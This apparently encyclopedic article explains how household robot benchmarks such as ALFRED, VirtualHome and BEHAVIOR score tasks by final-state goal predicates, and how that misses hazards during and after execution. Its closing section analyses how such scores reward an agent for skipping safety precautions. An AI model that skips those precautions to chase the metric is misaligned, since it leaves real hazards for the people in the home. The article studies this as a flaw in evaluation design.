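# Final-state goal predicates as the success criterion in household robot benchmarks

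## What it means to score a household task by its final state

Household robot benchmarks are standard sets of chores, such as washing a mug or packing a lunch, on which researchers compare AI systems that control robots. A system usually attempts each chore in a simulated home, and a program checks whether the state of that home meets a list of conditions, such as the mug being clean and the mug being in the coffee maker. Each condition is a predicate, a yes-or-no statement about the simulated world. A chore's goal condition is the combination of predicates that must hold for it to count as done. ALFRED and BEHAVIOR, two widely used benchmarks, work this way, and so do many tasks set in the simulator VirtualHome.

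A final-state score is computed only from the state of the home when the attempt ends, not from what the robot did to get there. The practice extends well beyond housework. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *SafeStage*, a safety benchmark for robot arms, that most tests of robot manipulation define success by a predicate on the endpoint, such as an object resting on a plate.

### Simulated homes and the predicates that describe them

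These benchmarks belong to embodied AI, the study of agents that perceive and act through a real or simulated body. An embodied agent changes its surroundings as it works, whereas in a passive task such as labelling photographs, the label on one photograph has no effect on the next. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra et al., 2022) treats this difference as central to the field. Simulators make embodied agents cheaper and safer to train. *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li et al., 2021) adds that simulated tests are easier to reproduce and fairer to compare.

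A simulator also lets designers leave out the parts of robotics they are not studying. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) uses AI2-THOR, a simulator with 120 indoor rooms, 30 of them kitchens. The agent sees the room through its own camera and chooses among 13 commands. Five move the agent or its view, seven act on objects (pick up, put, open, close, turn on, turn off, slice), and the last is Stop. The pick-up command works whenever the agent is close enough to the object and looking at it, so researchers don't have to solve the problem of grasping.

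A state is a full description of the home at one instant, including where each object is and whether it is dirty, hot, cut or switched on. An episode is one attempt at a task, and its trace is the complete sequence of states and actions. Every benchmark also needs an ending rule, which determines when an episode ends. In ALFRED, an episode ends when the agent issues the Stop command or reaches a limit on steps or failed actions.

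In the ALFRED task "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", the agent has to find a knife and a potato, cut the potato, heat a slice in the microwave and set it down. It succeeds if, at the end of the episode, at least one potato slice is both in the heated state and on any counter. The final state of the knife, the microwave door and the rest of the potato does not affect the result.

BEHAVIOR has 100 activities drawn from the American Time Use Survey, a US government record of how people spend their days. Each predicate takes one or two objects and returns true or false, as in cooked(apple) or ontop(apple, table). The simulator computes the answer from physical quantities, so cooked(apple) depends on the simulated apple's temperature history. A goal condition combines predicates with "and", "or" and "not", and with quantifiers such as "every" and "at least *n*".

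### The planning problem

Judging a task by its outcome is an older idea than these simulators. It comes from classical planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead to a goal. *Grounding Classical Task Planners via Vision-Language Models* (2023) defines a planning problem by five elements: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $f$, an initial state $s_0$ and a set of goal states $S_G \subset S$. The function $f$ takes a state and an action and gives the next state. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) repeats the textbook definition, in which $f$ is a partial function, meaning that it has no value where an action is impossible, such as putting a potato into a closed microwave.

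A plan is a sequence of actions $\pi = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Starting from $s_0$, each action produces a new state, $s_i = f(s_{i-1}, a_i)$. The plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and

$$s_n \in S_G .$$

*What's the Plan?* (2024) requires the final state to satisfy the goal conditions. The states $s_1$ to $s_{n-1}$ matter only because each has to permit the next action.

How permissive this is becomes clearer in STRIPS, a standard notation for planning problems. As *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains, a state in STRIPS is the set of facts that are true at that moment, and an action $a$ adds some facts and deletes others:

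$$s' = (s \cup \mathrm{add}(a)) \setminus \mathrm{del}(a).$$

Switching on the microwave adds the fact "the microwave is on" to the state and deletes "the microwave is off". The goal $G$, like the state $s$, is a set of facts, and $s$ counts as a goal state if it contains every fact in $G$, written $G \subseteq s$. Facts outside $G$ may take any value. If the description of a home has $n$ independent facts and the goal names $k$ of them, then $2^{n-k}$ different states satisfy it. For example, $G$ might require that a particular slice is hot and that it is on a particular counter. A state in which both facts hold satisfies this goal even if the tap is running and the stove is on.

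In practice, preconditions, the facts that must hold before an action is possible, specify what the simulated machinery allows, not whether the action is safe. For example, a simulated microwave will still run with a spoon inside it.

Classical planning also assumes that the world is static, which matters for harm that occurs after the plan ends. *Introduction to AI Planning* describes the classical model as fully observable, deterministic and static. In a static world, states change only when somebody acts, so nothing happens after the last action $a_n$, and a pot left on a lit burner never changes. Much later work relaxes one or more of these assumptions, and the household simulators relax several. An ALFRED agent sees only what its camera shows, and objects in BEHAVIOR fall, heat up and get wet under simulated physics. Both benchmarks still test success on the state after the last action.

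Shridhar and colleagues wrote ALFRED's task goals in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and used a planner to generate the demonstrations that agents learn from. BEHAVIOR's language, BDDL, uses PDDL's syntax for states but leaves out its actions, because the agent acts in a physical simulation, which doesn't need a symbolic list of moves. Srivastava and colleagues therefore define an activity only by two sets of states, the possible initial ones and the acceptable final ones.

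### Goals to reach and goals to keep

Researchers who program software agents have long distinguished two kinds of goal about states. In *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008), an achievement goal refers to a single state, which the agent tries to bring about, and a maintenance goal refers to many states, throughout which something must stay true. An agent drops an achievement goal once it has reached it, but keeps a maintenance goal after first satisfying it. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives the example of a thermostat, which has to hold the temperature within a range. In *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022) describe a Mars rover that has an achievement goal of performing an experiment and a maintenance goal of keeping enough charge to drive back to base. They argue that if the rover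 can foresee that the experiment will drain the battery too far, it seems rational to suspend or abandon the experiment.

Maintenance goals also come in weaker forms. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe one that lasts only until some other condition becomes true, and a reactive one, where the agent waits for something to go wrong and then corrects it. In a kitchen, "Keep metal out of the microwave until the heating is over" is an example of the first, and "If the fridge is open, close it again" is an example of the second.

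A test at $s_n$ works well for an achievement goal, such as the hot potato slice, but badly for a maintenance goal. If a designer added "there is no metal in the microwave" to the goal condition, the program would check it only at $s_n$, when the slice is on the counter and the microwave has probably stopped. Statements about a whole trace need a different language, usually a temporal logic, which can express "always" and "until".

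### Execution, residual and delayed hazards

Much of kitchen safety consists of maintenance goals, and hazards differ in when they exist. An execution hazard is a dangerous condition or event that occurs while the agent carries out the task. A residual hazard is a dangerous condition still present when the episode ends. A delayed hazard is harm that appears only after the last recorded state.

A task similar to the ALFRED one illustrates the first two. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models write plans for household chores, includes the task of microwaving a plate with one slice of potato on it. A metal spoon is already inside the microwave. If the agent starts the microwave without taking the spoon out, it creates an execution hazard, and if it then removes the spoon after heating, the final state shows no sign of the mistake. The kitchen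 also contains a metal plate, an expired potato and a dirty knife, all of which a careless plan might use. A stove burner that is still on when the food is ready is a residual hazard, as is an open fridge. Taking out the spoon and turning off the burner are mitigation steps, which remove or prevent a hazard but do nothing for the goal. Scenes in this benchmark contain 12 potential hazards on average, about five of them execution hazards and seven residual.

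Some hazards cause harm only after the robot has satisfied the goal predicate. In *SafeStage*, a robot placing an orange on a plate can let go from too high and satisfy the predicate for a moment before the orange bounces or rolls away. Luo and colleagues therefore keep the simulation running for five seconds after success, with the robot held still, and then check where things have come to rest. Five seconds is long enough for an orange but far too short for food to spoil in a fridge the robot left open, where the hazard is visible at once but the harm takes hours. *SPOC* (2026), a benchmark for safety-aware planning, handles slow hazards by requiring the agent to prevent them during the episode. The agent must turn off an appliance that poses a fire risk within a set number of steps, and must close the fridge after putting food in it. This removes the need to simulate the fire, but it works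 only for harms whose causes the designer has thought of in advance.

*SafeStage* instead puts residual and delayed hazards in one class and hazards that the robot finds on arrival in another. In one of its scenes, a white bottle leans on a coffee can, and the instruction is to move the can to a plate. A robot that simply obeys knocks the bottle over, but the goal test still passes because the can is on the plate. Luo and colleagues call this an unsafe success, meaning an episode that meets the goal condition but breaks a safety condition.

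### Why designers chose the final state

*Rearrangement* (2020), a position paper by Dhruv Batra and eleven colleagues, contains one of the plainest statements of the criterion. It proposed bringing a physical environment into a specified state as a single standard task for embodied AI. The state can be specified by a set of object positions, an image, a description in language, or time the agent spends in the room after it has been arranged correctly. Formally, the goal is a set of states that satisfy given predicates, and the paper does not specify the states the environment passes through on the way.

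Researchers adopted final-state scoring in large part to make results comparable. Research groups had been testing different robots with different sensors and reporting different measures. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) still makes this complaint, and it describes rearrangement as a class that includes most tasks in the field. A score that depends only on the outcome can rank a neural network trained on demonstrations and a hand-built planner by one primary number. Deitke and colleagues note that the 2020 iGibson navigation challenge would have accepted classical software as readily as a learned system, although the entrants used learned ones.

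Batra and colleagues also wanted programs to do the scoring. A simulator stores the position and temperature of every object, so a test on the final state needs no human observer and gives the same result each time. BEHAVIOR runs its checks in real time alongside the physics.

Srivastava and colleagues make two further arguments for what they call a "state-based definition". First, it accepts every satisfactory solution. In their activity of serving hors d'oeuvres, the sausages must end up together on one tray and the cherries on another, but the goal condition doesn't specify which tray holds which food. Benchmarks that require exact positions, or compare the agent's moves with a fixed plan, would penalize good work for irrelevant differences. Second, the definition is declarative, meaning it describes the result and leaves the method to the agent. They regard this as necessary for "a true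 benchmark of planning ability", since an agent that is given the steps doesn't have to plan them.

A practical advantage of declarative goals is that people without training in logic can write them. The BEHAVIOR team hired freelancers, who assembled initial and goal conditions from visual blocks and could press a button to check that a simulator could realise them. In one of their definitions, for packing a lunch, a hamburger and an apple start in the refrigerator and a bottle of water starts on the countertop. The goal is that all three are in a basket and the basket is on the countertop. This is a reasonable description of a packed lunch, but it omits the refrigerator door, so a robot can leave the door open and still meet the goal.

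The argument that final-state scoring is good because it accepts every route depends on routes with the same end being equally good. This is plainly true for the choice of tray but false for running a microwave with a spoon in it, and a goal set does not distinguish the two cases. The omission mattered little while agents rarely finished any task, because the pressing question was whether they could reach the goal at all. The ALFRED baseline model that did best in familiar rooms completed 4.0% of test tasks there and 0.4% in unfamiliar rooms, where people completed 91%.

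The designers also considered the rest of the room. *Rearrangement* calls for a "do no harm" test on the parts of the scene that the task does not involve. BEHAVIOR measures how far the agent displaced objects in the home, but treats this as a secondary measure of efficiency, like time taken and distance travelled, so an agent that scatters the contents of a kitchen can still earn the full primary score.

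## The scoring rules of ALFRED, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR

How much a final-state score misses depends on rules that differ between ALFRED, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, such as how a half-finished task is scored and whether anything outside the goal condition affects the result. The most important is the rule for when an episode ends, because it determines which state counts as final, and so whether an agent that has just met the goal still has time to switch off a burner or shut a door.

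### ALFRED

Shridhar and colleagues compute two scores from the last state of an episode. Task success is 1 if every requirement of the goal is met and 0 otherwise. Goal-condition success is the share of requirements that are met. The task of putting a hot potato slice on the counter has four requirements. A potato has to be sliced, a slice has to be hot, a slice has to be on a counter, and the same slice has to be both hot and on the counter. An agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter meets two of the four and scores 50%. If it also heats another slice and leaves it in the microwave, it scores 75%, but its task success is still 0.

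An agent can earn partial credit without understanding the task. Shridhar and colleagues trained a version of their baseline model without the language instructions that specify the task. In familiar rooms it completed 0.2% of the test tasks but met 5.0% of the requirements, because it handled objects it knew from training and some of them happened to be relevant. The best baseline met 9.4% of the requirements in those rooms.

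Both scores also have a path-weighted version, which takes the length of the episode into account. If $s$ is either score, $\hat{L}$ is the number of actions the agent took and $L^*$ is the number in the demonstration, the path-weighted score is

$$p_s = s \times \frac{L^*}{\max(L^*, \hat{L})}.$$

Under ALFRED's path weighting, an agent that takes 100 actions where the demonstration took 50 keeps half its score, while one that takes only 40 gets no bonus. The comparison is demanding because the planner that produced the demonstrations had the location of everything in the room and never had to search. Path weighting lowers people's success rate from 91.0% to 85.8%, and the best baseline's success rate in familiar rooms from 4.0% to 2.0%.

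Of ALFRED's success measures for a whole task, only the path-weighted ones depend on the agent's action trace, and only on its length. Some agents lost track of what they had done and heated the same egg in the microwave several times. Path weighting penalizes this only for the extra actions. Once an agent has used as many actions as the demonstration, closing the microwave door lowers its score as much as turning on the spot does.

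An ALFRED episode ends when the agent issues a Stop command, takes more than 1,000 steps, or fails more than 10 actions. Failed actions include bumping into a wall and trying to pick up something that cannot be picked up, such as a countertop. Shridhar and colleagues introduced the two limits to encourage efficiency and reliability. The limit on failed actions restricts collisions only slightly, because an agent can fail ten times without ending the episode. A bump counts the same as a badly aimed grab, and switching on a microwave with a spoon inside does not count as a failure.

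*OPEx* (2024), a study of language-model agents on ALFRED, describes an episode as ending once the agent has met the goal. The original ALFRED paper supports a different reading, since it defines Stop as the action an agent predicts "to end the episode" and gives the two limits as the only other endings. Shridhar and colleagues also suggest that training a model to estimate its own progress may help it predict Stop, which would be of little use if the simulator ended successful episodes by itself.

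An ALFRED agent can therefore keep acting after it has met the goal. Once it has put the hot slice on the counter, it can go back and close the microwave without affecting its task success. But if it picks the slice up again and issues Stop while holding it, it fails the task.

Shridhar and colleagues also test single steps. The agent follows the demonstration up to some point, such as having a knife in hand, and must then complete the next step alone. A task has 7.5 such steps on average. Using an appliance was among the easiest parts of the benchmark. Models succeeded at heating and cooling about 90% of the time, because microwaves look much alike from one kitchen to the next. The test did not check whether the agent used the appliance safely.

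### VirtualHome

VirtualHome originally had no goal predicates. For *VirtualHome* (2018), Puig, Ra and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe household chores and write each one as a program, a list of simple steps such as walking to the television and switching it on. They then trained models to produce such programs from a description or a video. Shridhar and colleagues point out that no agent in this setting sees the room through its own camera and reacts to what happens. In a comparison of benchmarks, Srivastava and colleagues count 549 activities in VirtualHome, far more than ALFRED's seven task types, but class it as a test of planning without physical dynamics.

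Puig, Ra and colleagues scored a program mainly by its overlap with the program the worker had written. They found the longest list of steps that appears in the same order in both programs, with gaps allowed (the longest common subsequence), and divided its length by that of the longer program. If the worker wrote five steps for making toast and the model produced the same five plus a sixth that unplugs the toaster, the overlap is 5/6, or 83%. They also recorded whether the simulator could run the program.

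This score measures the process but not its safety. It rewards resemblance to one person's way of doing the chore, so a sensible precaution lowers the score as much as a pointless detour, and an unsafe step is not penalized if the worker wrote it too. The objection that Srivastava and colleagues raised against fixed plans also applies here, since two equally good programs can share few steps.

Later work on VirtualHome introduced goal predicates. In *Watch-And-Help* (2020), Puig, Shu and colleagues had an AI agent watch a demonstration of a chore, infer its goal and help a simulated partner reach the same goal in another home. They wrote each goal as a set of predicates with counts, such as two plates on the dinner table. An episode ended as soon as all the predicates held, or after 250 steps. They measured the success rate and how much faster the partner finished with help than alone.

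Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022) tested language models that write plans as short computer programs. In *ProgPrompt*, they ran each program in VirtualHome and compared the resulting state with the facts that the task required. Their partial-credit measure is goal-conditions recall. If $g$ is the set of required facts and $g'$ is the set of facts that the plan achieved, then

$$\mathrm{GCR} = 1 - \frac{|g \setminus g'|}{|g|},$$

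where $g \setminus g'$ contains the required facts that the plan failed to bring about. A plan succeeds if its recall is 1. In statistics, recall has a counterpart called precision, which here would be the share of the plan's changes that the task had asked for. Precision would fall if the plan also left the tap running or emptied a cupboard onto the floor. Recall is unaffected.

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) tests language models on both VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, with goals that can cover more than the final state. It expresses these goals in a form of linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of states. For VirtualHome, a goal can include actions that must occur somewhere in the plan, since some chores don't lastingly change the home. The notation could also express that an action must never occur, but the goals in this benchmark describe what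 the task requires.

VirtualHome supplies the homes and the actions, but each group of researchers has added its own test, so a success rate reported "on VirtualHome" can mean several things.

### BEHAVIOR's goal language and the Q score

BEHAVIOR has always had goal predicates. Its goal language, BDDL, names objects by their entries in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, so `candle.n.01` means a candle in the word's first listed sense. In BEHAVIOR's documentation, the definition of a task to assemble gift baskets lists the objects, including four candles, then the predicates that hold at the start, such as each candle being on a table, and then the goal. The goal uses variables, as in "inside ?candle ?wicker_basket", and quantifiers such as "forall" and "forpairs". With "forpairs", each candle must be in a basket of its own, but any such pairing satisfies the goal.

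To score partial progress, Srivastava and colleagues first rewrite the goal condition as a list of options $C_1, C_2, \dots$, each a complete way of satisfying it. An option consists of literals, meaning predicates about particular objects, such as "candle 1 is inside basket A", or their negations. All the literals in an option have to be true for that option to count as complete. The success score $Q$ of a state $s$ is the share of true literals in whichever option comes closest:

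$$Q(s) = \max_i \frac{|\{\,l \in C_i : l \text{ is true in } s\,\}|}{|C_i|}.$$

For example, in a small version of the gift-basket task, two candles and two cookies must be divided between baskets A and B so that each basket gets one of each. There are two ways to place the candles and two ways to place the cookies, which makes four options with four literals each. Suppose the agent has put candle 1 in basket B and candle 2 and cookie 1 in basket A, while cookie 2 is still on the table.

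| Candles in this option | Cookies in this option | True literals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in A, 2 in B | 1 in A, 2 in B | cookie 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 in A, 2 in B | 1 in B, 2 in A | none | 0/4 |
| 1 in B, 2 in A | 1 in A, 2 in B | candle 1, candle 2, cookie 1 | 3/4 |
| 1 in B, 2 in A | 1 in B, 2 in A | candle 1, candle 2 | 2/4 |

The highest share is 3/4, so $Q = 0.75$. If the agent puts cookie 2 into basket B, $Q$ rises to 1. If it puts the cookie into basket A, $Q$ stays at 0.75, because no option allows two cookies in one basket. Because $Q$ is the highest share across the options, the agent loses no points by choosing a different arrangement from the one a designer had in mind.

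All literals in an option have equal weight, however hard they are to achieve, and near misses earn nothing. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) tested a robot controller on eight instances of attaching a camera to a tripod and building a cabinet. It scored 0 on every one because a part that is almost attached counts as unattached.

Srivastava and colleagues defined $Q$ for every step of an episode, so it can rise and fall as the agent works. They plotted it over time for human demonstrations and used it to reward agents in training. $Q$ is still not a process-level score, because at each step it depends only on the state at that moment, and a state that scores 0.75 does so whether the agent placed the cookies gently or threw them.

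### How a BEHAVIOR episode ends

BEHAVIOR agents have no Stop command, so the simulator ends the episode. The agents move the robot's joints directly or, in some of the 2021 experiments, choose among six ready-made movements: going to an object, grasping it, placing it on something, placing it inside something, opening an object and closing it.

The code of OmniGibson, the simulator in which BEHAVIOR now runs, ends a household task when it reaches a step limit or passes a goal test. The test, *predicate_goal*, runs at every step and passes once all the predicates are satisfied. The simulator runs 30 steps per second of simulated time, so the goal has to hold for only one step, or a thirtieth of a second.

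Unlike in ALFRED, a BEHAVIOR episode ends as soon as the agent completes the last predicate, so the agent has to deal with every hazard, such as a burner left on, before then. An object that is in the right place for an instant and then rolls away can also complete the goal, whereas in ALFRED the slice has to be on the counter when the agent stops. If a BEHAVIOR episode runs out of time, only the last state counts, so an agent that had three of four cookies in place and then knocked one out gets credit for two.

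OmniGibson can end an episode for rough handling. BEHAVIOR's documentation describes another task in the same simulator, in which the robot has to reach a point with its arm. That task ends if the robot collides too often, and its reward includes a collision term. The household task has no collision limit or collision term, so leaving them out was a design choice rather than a software limitation.

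### The disturbance measures and the BEHAVIOR Challenge

In 2021, BEHAVIOR had six secondary metrics alongside $Q$. Four measured effort: simulated time, the distance the robot's base travelled, and the distances its left and right hands moved while touching an object. The other two measured disturbance. Srivastava and colleagues call them kinematic disarrangement, the amount by which the agent displaced things, and logical disarrangement, the number of changes it caused in the predicates that describe the home.

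An evaluator can compute either disturbance measure by adding up changes throughout the episode or by comparing only two moments, such as the start and the end. If a robot pushes a chair one metre aside to reach a shelf and later pushes it back, the accumulated kinematic disarrangement is two metres, but the difference between start and end is zero. Similarly, opening and closing a fridge makes two logical changes in total but leaves none at the end. The choice matters for safety because the accumulated form, which depends on the trace, can register disturbances during execution that a comparison of start and end misses.

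Neither object displacement nor the number of logical changes separates harm from useful work. Carrying an apple to a basket displaces the apple, and switching on a burner is one logical change whether or not there is a pot on it. Srivastava and colleagues partly correct for this by expressing each secondary metric relative to human performance on the same activity, using 500 virtual reality demonstrations that total 758.5 minutes. A robot that has to move ten objects is therefore compared with a person who had to move the same ten. If the robot disturbs far more than the person did, it has probably done something unnecessary, but not necessarily anything dangerous.

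The competition does not use the disturbance measures. Since 2025 the benchmark's organisers have run an annual BEHAVIOR Challenge on tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, an enlarged version with 1,000 activities. The first edition had 50 tasks, and its *Evaluation and Rules* rank entries by $Q$ at the end of the episode, averaged over the tasks. The secondary metrics are simulated time, distance travelled and displacement of the hands. The organisers clarified that these would be used only to break ties (BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2025).

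The second edition doubled the number of tasks to 100. Under the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* (2026), the ranking score is again the fraction of goal predicates satisfied at the end of the episode, and the same three measures break ties. Neither year's metrics include disarrangement.

The tie-breakers have had almost no influence. On the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025), fourteen of the eighteen teams scored above zero, each with a different $Q$. Time, distance and hand movement could have affected only the order of the four teams that scored zero. Exact ties between working systems are unlikely because $Q$ is averaged over many tasks and instances, so restoring disarrangement as another tie-breaker would change very little.

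The organisers restrict how entrants may reach the goal. Teams have to submit the code that connects their system to the simulator, and the organisers inspect it by hand to check that nobody teleports the robot or edits an object's state directly. In 2026, teams also had to submit videos from the robot's head and wrist cameras. These rules keep the contest fair, but a robot that breaks a vase on its way to the kitchen violates none of them, even if its cameras record the damage. Rasouli and colleagues have since measured how safely robots handle objects in these tasks and what happens to the surroundings, but these measurements are not part of the official ranking.

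An episode in the challenge ends when the goal is met or the time limit runs out. In 2025 the limit was twice the average time people took to demonstrate the task, and in 2026 it was one and a half times that average. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives average demonstration times of 397 seconds for the 2025 tasks and 352 seconds for the 2026 tasks, so the average limit was about 13 minutes of simulated time in 2025 and about 9 minutes in 2026.

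The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) added a limit on computing time to keep entrants' systems responsive. Each episode has a budget of one second of real time per simulated step, or about 10.85 hours for the longest task. An agent that exceeds this budget scores zero, whereas one that reaches the step limit keeps the partial credit for its last state.

Larchenko and colleagues ran about 9,000 evaluation episodes while preparing their 2026 entry. To save time, they kept one simulator running for many episodes, but they had to restore the whole scene before each one. Otherwise, changes outside the task, such as opened appliances, moved furniture and spilled particles, could carry over from the previous episode. These changes matter to the official score only if they affect a goal predicate.

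### Current results

In 2021, Srivastava and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms on the 12 simplest activities. The algorithm that moved the robot's joints directly scored 0 on all of them. The other, which chose among ready-made movements, scored 0.13 on bringing in wood and 0 on the rest.

Results on the full-length tasks have since improved quickly. A paper by He and colleagues, who came second in 2026, lists the official results of the six best entries on hidden test instances. The last column of the table below can be calculated from the other two using $Q = p + (1-p)\,m$, where $p$ is the share of episodes that are full successes, each worth 1, and $m$ is the average score of the other episodes.

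| Entry | $Q$ | Full success | Average $Q$ of the other episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective (2025 winner, 50 tasks) | 0.260 | 12.4% | 0.16 |
| The North Star (2026, 1st) | 0.683 | 48.2% | 0.39 |
| IF1001 (2026, 2nd) | 0.615 | 41.2% | 0.35 |
| Cyber (2026, 3rd) | 0.596 | 39.6% | 0.33 |
| Anyverse (2026, 4th) | 0.498 | 32.0% | 0.26 |
| Autolab (2026, 5th) | 0.495 | 30.9% | 0.27 |
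| XYRobot (2026, 6th) | 0.484 | 28.9% | 0.27 |

The improvement is large, although the two years are not strictly comparable because the tasks and time limits differ. A team called The North Star came fourth in 2025 with a $Q$ of 0.120. The 2026 winner, a team of the same name, completed nearly half its episodes in full and took less time relative to human demonstrators. Robots now finish household tasks often enough that how they finish them matters.

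General-purpose language models have also started to do well. Larchenko and colleagues, who had won in 2025 as the Robot Learning Collective, came ninth in 2026 with a $Q$ of 0.446 and 27.3% full success on the public instances. For 14 tasks on which their trained controller was weak, they gave control to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after it had practised each task in the simulator. It averaged 0.639 on these tasks, compared with 0.108 for the trained controller. The model used camera images, depth measurements and the robot's joint positions, but had no contact or force sensor, so it had to judge visually whether the robot was holding something firmly.

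Very different performances can produce the same average $Q$. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports results for A²-MEAS, the method behind Anyverse's entry, on ten public instances of each task. The system averaged 0.700 both on spraying fruit trees and on tidying a bathroom. It sprayed the trees completely in seven of the ten episodes and earned nothing in the other three. It tidied the bathroom completely in only two episodes and met an average of 62.5% of the goal in the other eight.

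The organisers prefer $Q$ to a plain success rate because it is smoother and gives credit for meaningful progress. That is a good reason for comparing learning methods with it, but a less convincing one for a household, where a half-finished task can be worse than one the robot never started. For example, a robot that takes food out of the freezer but runs out of time before cooking it may earn partial credit even though it has left the food to thaw.

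Scores also vary between runs, because the simulator does not always produce the same outcome from the same controller. The organisers therefore forbid teams from repeating an instance and submitting the best attempt. He and colleagues' system completed 40.9% of the public instances on average, but they calculated that they could have reported 79.5% by taking the best result for each instance from all their past evaluations. Some of that difference comes from changes to the system between evaluations. Even so, a single successful run without an accident is weak evidence that a robot will succeed again in the same kitchen or that it is safe.

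### Contemporaries that penalised disturbance or force

Other research groups were already counting side effects when BEHAVIOR appeared. In *Visual Room Rearrangement* (2021), by Weihs, Deitke and colleagues, an agent looks at a tidy room and must restore it after some objects have been moved. The partial-credit measure is the share of misplaced objects that the agent puts right, but it drops to zero if the agent misplaces anything that was in order before. This is still a final-state score, but unlike with $Q$, the goal covers every movable object in the room, so much less damage can go unscored. The approach works because the task is to restore a known arrangement, whereas most chores, such as cooking, have no reference for how the whole home should look afterwards.

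*ManipulaTHOR* (Ehsani, Han and colleagues, 2021) tests a robot arm that has to pick up an object and carry it to a given point. It reports the ordinary success rate and a stricter one, success without disturbance, which counts only the successful episodes in which the arm moved no other object. The difference between the two rates shows how often the arm completed the task but moved something else. Success without disturbance is a safe success rate whose only safety condition is that nothing else moved. An episode fails that condition whether the arm nudges a cushion or knocks over a glass.

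*Habitat 2.0* (2021), by Szot, Clegg and colleagues, checks more of the execution trace than the other benchmarks. It is a simulator with a set of household tasks, such as tidying a house and setting a table. It penalises the robot during training for the force of its collisions, and in the household tasks it also fails any episode in which the total contact force exceeds a limit. A comparison of final states would miss this hazard if everything were back in its place at the end. However, a force limit doesn't detect hazards that involve little force, such as lighting a burner under an empty pan.

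These measures show that simulators could already detect some side effects in 2021, and that researchers could include them in a benchmark's main score. Each suits a narrow class of tasks in which the main danger is unwanted contact or movement. BEHAVIOR covers cooking, cleaning and storage, where many hazards are states of appliances or combinations of objects. Its two disarrangement metrics would have needed additional rules to detect these hazards.

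### The rules side by side

The table lists the rules for the three benchmarks, with separate lines for the later VirtualHome tests and the two editions of the BEHAVIOR Challenge. The entry for BEHAVIOR's ending rule follows the current simulator code.

| Benchmark | Basis of the score | Moment of scoring | Ending rule | Effect of anything outside the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED | Whole goal condition, or share of its requirements | Last state | Agent's Stop command, 1,000 steps, or more than 10 failed actions | Only the number of actions, in the path-weighted versions |
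| VirtualHome (2018) | Overlap with a worker's program | The written program | End of the program | Any extra step can lower the overlap |
| *Watch-And-Help* | Predicates with counts | Every step | All predicates true, or 250 steps | Only speed, as a separate measure |
| *ProgPrompt* | Share of required facts | Last state | End of the program | None on recall; executability is a separate measure |
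| BEHAVIOR (2021) | $Q$ for the closest option | Every step | All predicates true, or step limit | None on $Q$; six secondary metrics, two of them for disturbance |
| BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) | Average $Q$ over 50 tasks | Last state | All predicates true, or twice the average human time | Time, distance and hand movement, to break ties |
| BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) | Average $Q$ over 100 tasks | Last state | All predicates true, or 1.5 times the average human time; zero if computing time runs out | Time, distance and hand movement, to break ties |

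## What these rules reward an agent for doing

An agent that maximises its score takes a precaution only if it raises the score. Under a final-state score, a mitigation step raises the score only if the goal condition covers the hazard. How much the step lowers the score, if at all, depends on what ends the episode and whether the score counts steps.

### When the simulator ends the episode

Suppose a robot in BEHAVIOR has to fry an egg and put it on a plate. The episode ends once the egg is served, so a careful robot has to turn off the burner first. The only drawback is the time this takes. The time limit in the 2026 challenge averages about nine minutes, and a ten-second detour affects whether the robot succeeds only if it would otherwise have finished in the last ten seconds.

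Some goals end the episode before the agent can make the scene safe. If the only predicate is cooked(egg), it becomes true while the egg is over the heat, so nearly every success ends with the burner on. A safety test at that moment would penalize the agent for a burner it had no chance to turn off.

The rule also limits what agents can learn. An agent that trains by trial and error in such episodes never acts once the chore is done, so it gets no practice at making the kitchen safe afterwards.

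### When the agent decides to stop

Suppose an ALFRED agent that has met the goal takes $m$ mitigation steps before it issues Stop, and each step has a probability $q$ of accidentally undoing the goal. Its expected task success is then

$$(1-q)^m ,$$

compared with 1 if it stops at once. With a 2% risk per step, five steps lower expected success to $0.98^5 \approx 0.90$. With no risk at all, mitigation only equals stopping at once, so an agent that cares about nothing but the score never has a reason to prefer it. The 2% is an illustration. ALFRED's commands seldom disturb anything by accident, but a robot under simulated physics can knock over a plate while reaching for a knob.

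An agent has to take some precautions before it reaches the goal, such as taking the spoon out of the microwave. In ALFRED, each badly aimed grab at the spoon counts toward the limit on failed actions.

A small penalty would change the agent's choice in the first example. If an unsafe success lost $\lambda$ points, stopping at once would earn $1-\lambda$ and mitigation would earn 0.90, so mitigation would be the better choice whenever $\lambda$ exceeded about 0.10.

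### When the score counts steps

Path weighting penalizes precautions that would otherwise only go unrewarded. Shridhar and colleagues report that ALFRED's demonstrations average 50 actions. The table shows how five mitigation steps affect the path-weighted score of an agent that meets the goal.

| Length of demonstration | Agent's actions without mitigation | Score without mitigation | Score with five mitigation steps |
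|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

An agent that finishes in five fewer steps than the demonstration can use those steps for safety without lowering its score. A slow agent loses little by adding safety steps, because it has already lost most of its score to the length penalty. The pressure to skip them is greatest on an efficient agent doing a short chore, so it grows as agents improve, until they become faster than the demonstrations.

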